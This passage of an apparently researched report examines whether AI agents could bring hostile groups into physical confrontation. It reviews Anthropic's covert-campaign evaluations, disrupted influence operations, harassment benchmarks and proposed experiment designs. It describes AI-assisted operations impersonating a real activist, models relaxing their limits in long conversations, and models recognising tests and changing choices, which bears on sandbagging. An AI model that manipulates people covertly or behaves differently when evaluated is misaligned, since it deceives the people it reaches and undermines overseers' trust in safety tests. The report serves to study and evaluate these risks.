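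Schiavo's part is more revealing than the number of guests, because the agents had found a stranger who would do, unpaid, what they could not do themselves. While they waited for her reply, they recorded her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She writes that this both flattered her and filled her with dread, although she tries hard not to think of AI systems as people. She sent them three emails in a little over an hour that afternoon and decided to go to the park the next day even though they had not confirmed. She received the story less than an hour before the event began.

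AI Digest also mentions a follow-up picnic, for which Schiavo had offered to supply cake. Current agents would probably avoid many of the failures of 2025, such as the broken links and the invented list, but they might not have the same appeal. The guests were curious about an event organised by AI, it was friendly, and nobody had to hide who had organised it. An agent posing as a human organiser would lose that novelty and would be asking people to do something much less pleasant.

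### Covert operations that used AI

Covert operators have had access to better models than those in the park. Anthropic describes nine influence operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale. Category 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to 6, mean it spread further.

| Operation | What it made or ran with Claude | Category | Audience that Anthropic could find |
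| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio and Telegram content | 4 | Listeners to an FM station; local news outlets also carried the material |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Little visible engagement |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Software for about 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 | Large figures from its own software, which Anthropic could not verify |
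| Staff and contractors for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Not given | About 2,000 views for one post; other text went on air |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | 3 | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 false headlines and 300 stories | 3 | No sign of a wider audience |
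| Iranian opposition network | Posts, videos and the impersonation of an activist | 2 | Mainly the network's own media and accounts |
| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 | No real people |
| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake accounts; testimony for the United Nations | 3 | Unconfirmed |

Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The largest real audiences belonged to radio and television stations that already had listeners and viewers, much as the American activists in Houston already had a network. Claude let one person produce content that would otherwise have required a staff, but it could not provide an audience for that content.

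These failures are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic often caught an operation while the operators were still building it, as X did with some of the Chinese bots, so several never had time to find an audience. Anthropic also can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude. Most of the nine operations tried to change opinions, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of the nine brought people to a gathering.

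One operation came closer to mobilising people. The Iranian opposition network had an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then imitate him on Telegram in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were speaking to an AI-assisted account. The agent relied on the kind of personal trust that the Internet Research Agency had lacked in Houston. Anthropic doesn't say whether any contact acted as a result.

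In the Syrian operation described earlier, the operator tried to pay people to report on Uyghur soldiers. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception would sound convincing. The operator still directed the work, and Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. The case shows that AI can remove a language barrier to recruitment, but Anthropic does not report whether anybody accepted the payment.

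The request closest to physical harm came from the Central African operation. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. This could have endangered those people without the operator having to persuade any member of the public to turn up. Claude refused, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

### Protests that carry a risk

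People risk more by joining an offline confrontation than by voting or going to a park for a story, because they might be hurt or arrested. The closest experiments are on protest, and humans ran all of them. No known experiment has tested whether AI can get people to attend a protest.

An instigator who convinces people that a protest will be large may make them less likely to join. In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked people whether they planned to join an upcoming protest in Hong Kong's movement against authoritarian rule, and how many others they expected. The day before the protest, they gave some of them truthful information about other people's plans (2017 working paper, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*). People who raised their estimate of the crowd became less likely to go, and those who lowered it became more likely,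 apparently because they treated other protesters as replacements for themselves.

In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues studied 1,464 supporters of opposing left-leaning and right-leaning movements in Germany, who had attended five earlier protests on average. Each supporter saw either a low or a high official estimate of turnout for each side. When they expected more people on their own side, left-leaning supporters became more willing to protest and right-leaning supporters became less willing. Hager and colleagues think the left had stronger social reasons for going.

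In the German experiments, the expected number of opponents made no difference to either side. The other side was coming in any case, and only the estimate of its size varied. The result is therefore compatible with Houston, where the counter-protesters came because of the rally against Islam. People may care much more about whether their opponents show up at all than about whether there are 50 or 500 of them.

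Both studies suggest that an AI agent could not rely on a false report of high turnout to draw a crowd, because the report might attract people, put them off or make no difference, depending on the group. However, the German study measured only what people intended to do, and the Hong Kong study gave participants true information from researchers. People might react differently to a stranger's claim.

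Payment can also get people to turn up. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) found that Hong Kong students randomly chosen to receive an indirect incentive to attend one protest were also more likely to attend a protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. So people can start taking part, and continue, without first being persuaded. But these students were joining a large existing movement, and nobody asked them to seek out an opponent.

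| Act | Evidence with AI | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating an opinion | Large randomised experiments | Strong effects in open conversations, weak ones in covert arguments |
| Signing a petition or donating | Large randomised experiments | Strong effects within minutes, among paid participants |
| Voting | Self-reports; official records only for a simple older chatbot | Mixed |
| Attending a friendly event | One demonstration without a comparison group | 23 guests, with a lot of human help |
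| Joining a risky protest or meeting an opponent | No known experiment | Unknown |

Researchers have therefore tested AI properly only on acts that people can complete at a screen. The results may not hold for the acts further down the table, because even going from changing people's opinions to getting them to sign a petition changed which strategies worked and which people responded.

A small effect could still be enough, because a confrontation needs few people. The rally in Houston drew only a dozen. If an agent had 10,000 conversations, as the assistant in Wisconsin did, and persuaded one person in a thousand to go somewhere, ten people would go. At that rate, an experiment with about 1,500 people in its AI group, like the one on donations, would persuade only one or two people on average, and there would be about a one in five chance that it persuaded none. The usual persuasion experiments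 are therefore too small to rule out an effect of this size. But the agent would also need to get those ten people, scattered across Wisconsin, to the same town on the same day as their opponents.

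## What do current evaluations of AI models test?

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations before they release a new model. The published test closest to a staged confrontation comes from Anthropic. In it, a model runs a covert campaign on simulated social media, and in one of the two scenarios it must inflame divisions between demographic groups. The best models now score close to the maximum. But the test measures how well a model runs a campaign, and no real person sees or reacts to it.

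### A covert campaign on simulated platforms

Anthropic introduced the test in its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety. The model works as an agent with tools for imitation social media platforms. Moderators and opponents of the campaign obstruct it, so it has to do more than write good posts.

In the voter suppression scenario, the model runs accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and tries to reduce enthusiasm and turnout for a political candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and stir up hostility between them with emotional messages adapted to each culture. Neither scenario involves specific people who are already in conflict.

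Anthropic runs the test on a helpful-only model, a version with reduced harmlessness training, because the ordinary version refuses the task.

The first version of the test had 70 success criteria per scenario, and the score was the average share that a model met.

| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
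| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

On average, Mythos Preview met about 29 of the 70 criteria for polarization. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign. It could not effectively manage a network of false personas on its own or coordinate what they posted. Outside evaluators got results consistent with this.

### A harder test and higher scores

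Anthropic had substantially revised the test by July, because platforms' defences and real influence operators' methods had both become more sophisticated. In the version described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model must obtain the contact details that new accounts require. It can read replies to its posts, and the operator may change the campaign's goal halfway through. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how much each one can do.

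The new version has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level, up from three. The published score, out of 32 points, is the median of the eight runs at the hardest level.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 the highest scores reported in points so far. The two are the same model with different safeguards.

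| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Domestic polarization, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

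Claude's scores on the polarization task in April (42 percent) and September (89 percent, or 28.5 of 32 points) can't be compared directly. Anthropic changed the environment, the difficulty levels and the scoring together, and its later tables don't include Mythos Preview, so no model has a score on both versions. Anthropic meant the revised version to be harder, yet even Sonnet 5, the weakest model in the second table, earned 69 percent of the points for polarization. The models may have improved quickly between the two versions, or the new points may be easier to earn.

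Scores within the revised version are easier to compare. In the polarization scenario, they rose by five points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

### What a gap of 2.5 points can show

In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. Less than six weeks later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range the company associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. In the polarization scenario, the two models' scores differ by only 2.5 points.

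Mythos 5 also scored 2.5 points below Opus 5 in that scenario, and Anthropic described those two models as scoring comparably overall. In the other comparison, the same gap separated a model well below the danger level from one that might have reached it.

Whether 2.5 points could be chance depends on how much a model's score varies from run to run, which Anthropic doesn't report for this test. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s points. The median of eight runs then has a standard error of about 0.41s, and for the difference between two such medians:

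standard error ≈ √2 × 0.41s ≈ 0.58s

If s were 1 point, the gap would be more than four standard errors, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it. If s were 4 points, the gap would be about one standard error, and two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The voter suppression scenario gives better evidence that Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5, because Mythos 5.1 beat it by 6 points. The average gap across both scenarios is 4.25 points. Mythos 5.1 also beat every earlier model in both scenarios, which would be unlikely if it were no more capable.

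But a real improvement doesn't explain why Opus 5 was "well below" the danger level and Mythos 5.1 was not. If the range for the higher tier applies to each scenario separately, Mythos 5.1's polarization score of 28.5 points fell within it, so Opus 5 was at most 2.5 points short. In that case, the July judgement must have relied on more than the polarization score. Anthropic also thought Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, and a close reading of what the model did could support that view even if its score was high.

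Adding up points also hides which steps a model failed. A model could in principle earn 31 of the 32 points and still be unable to replace a banned account, so its campaign would end with the first ban. If any step between hostility and confrontation is very unlikely to succeed, the overall probability of confrontation is small, but strong performance on other steps can still produce a high points total.

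### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations on severe risks, defines two tiers for harmful manipulation:

| Tier | What the model must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors |
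| 2 | Run deceptive influence operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight; also build relationships on its own, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing |

Anthropic called the Tier 2 result for Mythos 5.1 "inconclusive" for two reasons. First, the test appears to be saturated, meaning the model scores at or near the maximum the simulation can measure, so the test no longer distinguishes well between models near the threshold. Second, Claude plays the people the campaign tries to influence, and a simulation can't establish the part of the Tier 2 definition that concerns what only humans can experience, such as coming to trust the model.

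The second reason is sound, but it would apply to any score. Even a perfect 32 wouldn't show whether real people came to trust the model, so this test can't establish that a model has reached Tier 2. A low score could show that a model hasn't reached it, because a model that can't keep a simulated campaign running would probably fail against real platforms too. But models now score near the top, so the test is largely no longer useful for ruling out Tier 2.

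Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, but it treated Opus 5 as having passed and applied the corresponding protections. For manipulation, Anthropic instead left the question open while it strengthens its mitigations and develops a more realistic evaluation.

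One reason to treat the two risks differently is that a biological weapon could kill far more people than a typical influence campaign. Another is that blocking manipulation would interfere with more legitimate work, because advertisers and political campaigns also write emotional messages for particular groups. Both reasons concern the consequences of being wrong, and neither makes it less likely that Mythos 5.1 has the capability.

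An AI agent could do well on such a test and still fail to get people onto the street. The Internet Research Agency would probably have done well on a test of running a campaign, yet only a dozen people came to its rally against Islam in Houston. Attending a rally can mean taking time off work, travelling across a city or risking arrest, none of which a simulated user has to do.

Simulated targets could also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Claude may play people who are more patient and reasonable than those who join street fights, and a crude provocation that fails on them might work on someone who is drunk and surrounded by friends. Anthropic has not published a comparison between its simulated users and real ones, so it is unclear which error is larger.

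The model may also notice that the platforms are fake, though the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behavior, not from the influence test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, showed signs of having treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent.

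cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. In the influence test, it could lower the score if the model stopped trying, or raise it if the model took risks that it would avoid on a real platform. Anthropic found no cases of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming when it monitored the model's use inside the company, which makes the first possibility somewhat less likely.

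### What the released models refuse

The released versions of Claude refused to run either campaign. Anthropic reports that the completion rate for Mythos Preview fell to nearly zero because the model generally refused at the start. Anthropic reports the same for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

These refusals are reassuring only about a very clumsy operator, because both scenarios plainly break Anthropic's rules and the operator gives the model the whole campaign at once. In the real operations that Anthropic shut down, Claude refused some explicit requests but still helped with ordinary-looking pieces of the work.

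Anthropic has since made its conversation tests more like this. For Mythos 5.1, it introduced 16 influence-operation scenarios, each producing 10 conversations. A simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose while asking for help with tasks such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing text. Some scenarios involve profiling dissidents and activists. Anthropic now counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure, even if the model stops before finishing.

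Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 still usually declined the most dangerous steps. In one influence-operation case, it helped with the legitimate messaging but refused to produce the coordinated schedule and false account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. It was less reliable in long conversations. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

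The results for related subjects are less encouraging. Without the extra instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about violent extremism and about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic later found that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. Someone trying to arrange a confrontation might ask for help with both.

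Anthropic also gives models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, in categories that include surveillance, unauthorised data collection and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7 percent of them, all but about 16, and Opus 5 refused 93.75 percent, all but about 7. Anthropic reports that the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came mostly from tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

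These figures leave out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds when customers use the models, so they probably understate the protection in practice. They are also weak evidence of how much a refusal hinders a determined operator, who can rephrase the request or use a model without such safeguards. In the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted, the operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found its most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos, in only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities rather than influence.

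### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on humans, which avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's test. Its researchers studied conversations about public policy, finance and health between an AI model and 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model could manipulate people when prompted to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. The results differed by topic and country.

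The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded separately, and found that frequent manipulation did not reliably predict success. An evaluator who counts manipulative tactics in transcripts could therefore rank models in the wrong order. Anthropic's test has a related problem, because it scores how well a model carries out a campaign but can't measure whether a real audience would have responded.

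The differences between topics and countries also make it risky to apply the results to a street confrontation. Someone who can be talked into a financial decision won't necessarily agree to face a rival group. As in the outside experiments on petitions and donations, the participants were volunteers, and the researchers did not recruit them for being hostile to anyone.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold covers behaviour, it could in principle include getting people to turn up in person, but one fight between two small groups would fall far short of a severe scale.

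### OpenAI's change of policy and the European code

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

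This approach has some advantages. An influence operation is often dangerous because of the operator's audience and money, which a test of the model can't measure, and investigators can see what real operators do. But they usually see an operation only after it has begun, and only if it uses OpenAI's own services. A ban also doesn't show what the model could do for someone who ignores it. Because persuasion isn't a tracked category, the framework sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards before a release.

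European rules partly fill this gap. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the code, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks it. Anthropic says it wrote its compliance framework, including the two tiers, partly to meet the code's requirements.

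The code mainly describes harmful manipulation as a strategic attempt to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. An attempt to send a dozen people to a mosque, or to make two teenagers fight, doesn't fit that description well, so a developer could fully meet the requirement without testing for this kind of harm.

A regulator can reasonably prioritize manipulation of large populations, since manipulating millions of voters would do more damage than causing one brawl. But automation could produce many small confrontations, each too minor to count, that together do serious harm.

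### Harassment of one person by another

The tests from Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not cover interpersonal hostility. Academic researchers came closer to testing it in 2025 with the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, in which one AI agent plays a harasser and another plays the victim over several turns. The researchers tried to break the models' safety training by tampering with the agents' memory, planning and training.

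Researchers tested two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After additional training on harassment, Llama produced harassment in about 96 percent of attempts, up from around 60 percent. Gemini produced it in nearly all attempts with or without the training. Refusals fell to one or two percent for both models. The most common results were insults and angry personal attacks.

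Both models are now old and were small or fast versions even then, so the rates don't describe current systems. Writing insults takes little skill, so the benchmark is more useful as a test of how easily safety training breaks. It can't show what a real victim would do, because another model plays the victim.

The benchmark also has the wrong structure for testing a staged confrontation, because the agent is one of the two parties to the quarrel. An instigator would want the agent to stay hidden while two other people turned on each other. The agent would then have to understand the relationship between two real people and influence both of them, which is harder to test than whether it will insult somebody.

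### Which links have a test

Existing tests cover the start of the chain from hostility to confrontation much better than the end.

| Link | Nearest test of a model | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parties are hostile | Anthropic's polarization scenario, in which the model looks for divisions between groups | Whether any particular people are hostile to each other |
| The agent knows who and where they are | Anthropic's tests of locating Twitter users and sorting fictional protesters | The two sides of a real quarrel |
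| Contact moves them to act | Anthropic's campaign with simulated targets; Google DeepMind's experiments with people | People who are already hostile, and acts that involve travel or danger |
| Both sides are present together | None | The whole link |
| The meeting becomes violent | None | The whole link |

Even where a test exists, its score can't be used directly in the chain. A score of 28.5 out of 32 is not a probability, and the change in belief that Google DeepMind measured is an average over people who mostly had no enemy to confront.

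There is no test of whether an agent can bring both sides together, and this could matter a great deal. In the illustrative example at the start, an agent that always succeeded at this step would produce ten times as many confrontations. It would have to coordinate two groups that don't trust each other, keep to a timetable and respond when one side changed its plans. Current agents are good at coordinating long tasks on a computer, but none of these tests shows whether they could coordinate people. The much weaker agents in the AI Village needed a human volunteer to run their event in the park.

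Anthropic's influence test provides some evidence about how many attempts one person could make. More attempts can raise the risk even if no single step becomes more likely to succeed. A model that can keep many accounts working for weeks with little supervision would let one person try far more often. But Anthropic fixes the size of the campaign in advance, so the score doesn't measure how many campaigns one person could run at once or what they would cost.

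## How could an evaluation measure this risk without causing harm?

No evaluator could justify the most direct test, which would be to give an AI agent two hostile groups and see whether it could make them meet. The people hurt might include passers-by who never agreed to take part. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. In the Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they therefore measured small, harmless acts.

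An evaluation of staged confrontations could use past events, simulated people or volunteers, but each leaves out an important part of how hostility leads to a physical meeting.

### Forecasting events that are already over

An evaluator could give the agent public posts written before a set of past rallies and ask how likely the opposing groups were to come into physical contact at each one. The answers can't affect the rallies, because they are over. But the rallies must have taken place after the model's training cutoff, or its answers may come from news coverage in the training data.

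A search tool could also find news of what happened at each rally, so the agent should see only a saved copy of what was public the day before. Someone must have saved that copy at the time, because organisers and platforms may delete event pages after trouble, and a later collection could miss the pages that matter most.

The agent should forecast conflict by place and date, never by named person. A list of people likely to fight would be mostly wrong, and it would be dangerous if it leaked. The people who wrote the posts also haven't agreed to be assessed. Researchers often give consent little attention. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9 percent of the Reddit research examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

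A good way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability of contact, and o is 1 if the groups came into contact and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose there was contact at 20 of 200 rallies. A forecaster who gave every rally a 10 percent chance would score 0.09. An agent would score 0.08 if it gave 30 percent to 40 of the rallies, 12 of which had contact, and 5 percent to the other 160, 8 of which had contact.

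This agent has learned something useful, since it put 12 of the 20 rallies with contact into a group of only 40. But its score is 11 percent better than the constant guess. A rule such as "expect contact if these groups fought last time" might do as well without any posts, so the evaluator should score that rule too, and preferably the local police's expectations.

The test also needs many rallies. With the same proportions but only 25 rallies, as in Gallacher's study, a different outcome at one rally with a 30 percent forecast would change the comparison by more than the agent's whole advantage.

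Even an excellent forecaster might be unable to cause a confrontation, since the groups arranged all these meetings themselves.

### Simulated populations

A simulation lets researchers run the same events twice, once with an influence campaign and once without. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues did this in *IO Factory* (2026), using 10,000 simulated civilians on an imitation social media platform. In the campaign runs, they added 1,000 AI operators guided by a hidden manager. They ran 13 matched pairs for each of two campaigns and measured how much further the civilians' beliefs moved when the operators were present.

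Beliefs moved in the intended direction on all three subjects. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. The results were statistically significant, so running the simulation again with the same settings would very probably move beliefs in the same direction.

The size of the effects depends heavily on those settings. Each time a civilian encountered a relevant post, the program calculated the change in belief roughly as follows:

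change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model rated how persuasive each post was, which way it pushed opinion and how certain that reading was. The researchers' settings determined the rest of the measured effect. Doubling the update rate would roughly double that effect without any change in the AI operators. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The civilians also never leave the platform, so the simulation can't measure whether anyone would turn up anywhere in person.

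One simulation can be checked against a real experiment. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* recreated the 2010 Facebook voting experiment with about 20,000 simulated users, whose characteristics came from census data and whose connections came from Twitter. Messages naming friends who planned to vote raised turnout much more than a general appeal did, as in the real experiment, but the sizes of the effects were very different from the real ones.

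| | Simulation | Real experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect on turnout of a message about friends | 3.9 percentage points | 0.39 percentage points |
| Votes gained through friends for each vote gained directly | 0.4 | 4.7 |

The simulated direct effect was ten times too large, and the ratio of friends' influence to the direct effect was less than a tenth of its real value. An evaluator therefore can't correct such a simulation by dividing every effect by ten. For a confrontation, the second error may be more serious, because friends persuaded people to join both the Dutch peace march and the Houston counter-protest.

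The researchers give several reasons for the differences. Their simulated users saw the messages for up to 30 days, whereas Facebook showed them only on election day. The simulated users also had no competing demands on their time and never met anyone face to face. The researchers note that other methods of contacting voters have raised turnout by 1 to 10 percent, so an effect of 3.9 points is possible.

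A more basic problem is how the simulated users voted. On election day, the program reminded each one of its stated likelihood of voting and asked for a 1 or a 0. They didn't have to travel to a polling station or take time off work. The researchers found that stated intentions reliably predicted the final vote, but the design made this very likely. In the Dutch petition campaign, many people who intended to sign never did. This gap between intending and acting is much of what an evaluator of confrontations needs to measure, and a simulation like this one removes it.

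The correct direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Facebook experiment is famous and was probably described in the language models' training data. Nobody has published a comparable result for an AI agent trying to bring hostile groups together, so a simulation of that would have to predict behaviour that the training data didn't describe.

Simulations are more useful for studying what the AI operators can do. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 10 AI operators on a simulated network with 40 simulated ordinary users and asked the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. No human told them how to coordinate. When the operators learned which accounts were on their side, they coordinated almost as well as when they held regular discussions and voted on strategy. Because this finding is about the operators,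 it depends less on whether the 40 users behaved like real people.

An agent's behavior in a simulation depends partly on the simulated people, because the agent responds to their replies. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated people than with real ones. A simulation can therefore show that an agent loses track of its accounts or fails to keep to a timetable, but it may mislead about how the same agent would treat real people.

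### Volunteers and a dull meeting

Evidence is missing on whether an AI agent can get real people to go somewhere. An evaluator could test this with a harmless but inconvenient act, such as attending a public meeting about changes to rubbish collection. Volunteers would agree beforehand that a person or an AI system might contact them about local events. The evaluator would then randomly assign each volunteer to no contact, an invitation from a skilled human organiser or an invitation from an AI agent, and count how many from each group came.

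A dull event is best because attendance then depends on the invitation rather than the event's appeal. The 23 guests at the AI Village's party in San Francisco came partly because the event was a novelty. Evaluators also have to count attendance at the door, since people may say they went when they didn't.

Suppose 2 percent of the volunteers would go without any contact, and the evaluator wants to know whether the AI agent can raise this to 4 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of people needed in each arm is:

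n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The three arms would therefore need about 3,420 people. If the true rates were 2 and 4 percent, about 23 people from the first arm and 46 from the AI arm would attend, so the result would depend on a difference of about 23 people.

Smaller differences need far more volunteers:

| Attendance in the two arms | People needed in each arm |
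| --- | --- |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 |
| 2% and 2.1% | 315,000 |

The last row is the most troubling because no affordable experiment could detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points, yet across 10,000 contacts that rise could bring out nearly as many people as attended the rally against Islam in Houston.

Persuasion experiments can use fewer people because their outcomes are easier to influence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI and paid humans at influencing people's answers to a quiz. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,050 participants, including 300 persuaders, for a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they expected.

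Volunteers who know each other create another difficulty. Someone invited by the AI agent might bring a friend from the group that was supposed to have no contact, which would make the invitation look less effective than it was. The evaluator could avoid this by assigning whole neighbourhoods to the same arm, but neighbours tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less new information. The sample then has to grow by a factor of:

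1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of volunteers in each neighbourhood, and r measures how alike volunteers in the same neighbourhood are. With 50 volunteers per neighbourhood and an r of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each arm would need about 2,260 people.

### Why a clear result would not settle the question

If the AI agent did double attendance, that would be the first good evidence that a modern AI system can get people to turn up in person. It wouldn't show that people would join a confrontation, because a meeting about rubbish takes up an evening, while a confrontation might lead to injury or arrest. The petition experiments also suggest that success on one measure is a poor guide to success on another.

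Volunteers who join a study and go to a council meeting are probably also more cooperative, and more trusting of an unknown organiser, than people who seek out enemies. The meeting has no opposing side, so the test can't show whether an agent could bring two hostile groups to the same place at the same time.

Some of these differences could make the test understate the risk. A person who hates a rival group may be much more willing to go to a rally against it than to a meeting about rubbish, just as petition signers mostly supported the cause already. So if the agent failed to fill the meeting, that would not prove it was harmless.

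### Comparison with a skilled human

The evaluation compares the AI agent with human organisers to measure the agent's uplift. The human arm needs several organisers with a record of getting people to attend events, because a single one might be unusually good or bad.

An agent could be more dangerous than these organisers without being more persuasive. If an organiser spends ten minutes on each volunteer, contacting 1,140 people takes 190 hours. An agent might do the same work with ten hours of supervision. If each approach brought 23 extra people to the meeting, the agent would bring 2.3 per hour of human work and the organisers 0.12. An evaluator who reported only the percentage attending would miss this difference.

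Ideally, the experiment should include a fourth arm that gets a plain automated reminder. Ordinary text messages already bring out a few extra voters per thousand. If the reminder filled as many seats as the AI agent did, the agent would have added nothing beyond what a simple message can do.

### How much researchers can withhold

People who know exactly what an experiment is testing may change their behaviour, so researchers often withhold some details until the end. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), volunteers talked to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive. The consent form said that they would not get every detail in advance, and the researchers later explained the incentive in full. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had talked to an AI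 that argued for a conspiracy theory got a correction before leaving.

Velez and colleagues told participants in their eight-week chatbot study that they might encounter persuasive information. They also built a system that immediately alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe conversations. The test in which an agent tries to raise attendance at a dull meeting would need something similar, because the agent might start to harass people who had said no.

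Akbulut and colleagues withheld more information from their participants. They asked participants to support petitions and donate part of a real bonus to civic organisations, without revealing that the team had invented the organisations. They also prevented participants from leaving the browser window to look the organisations up. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

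All these methods rely on being able to reverse the effects afterwards. Researchers can correct a false belief or return a donation, but they can't undo an injury. And even if everyone in two hostile groups consented to a staged encounter, the police officers, shopkeepers and passers-by would not have.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich chose to run an experiment without the participants' consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. They didn't tell the users, the moderators or Reddit until the experiment was over. The AI also inferred some users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to adapt its arguments to them.

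The accounts in the Reddit experiment posed as real people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience.

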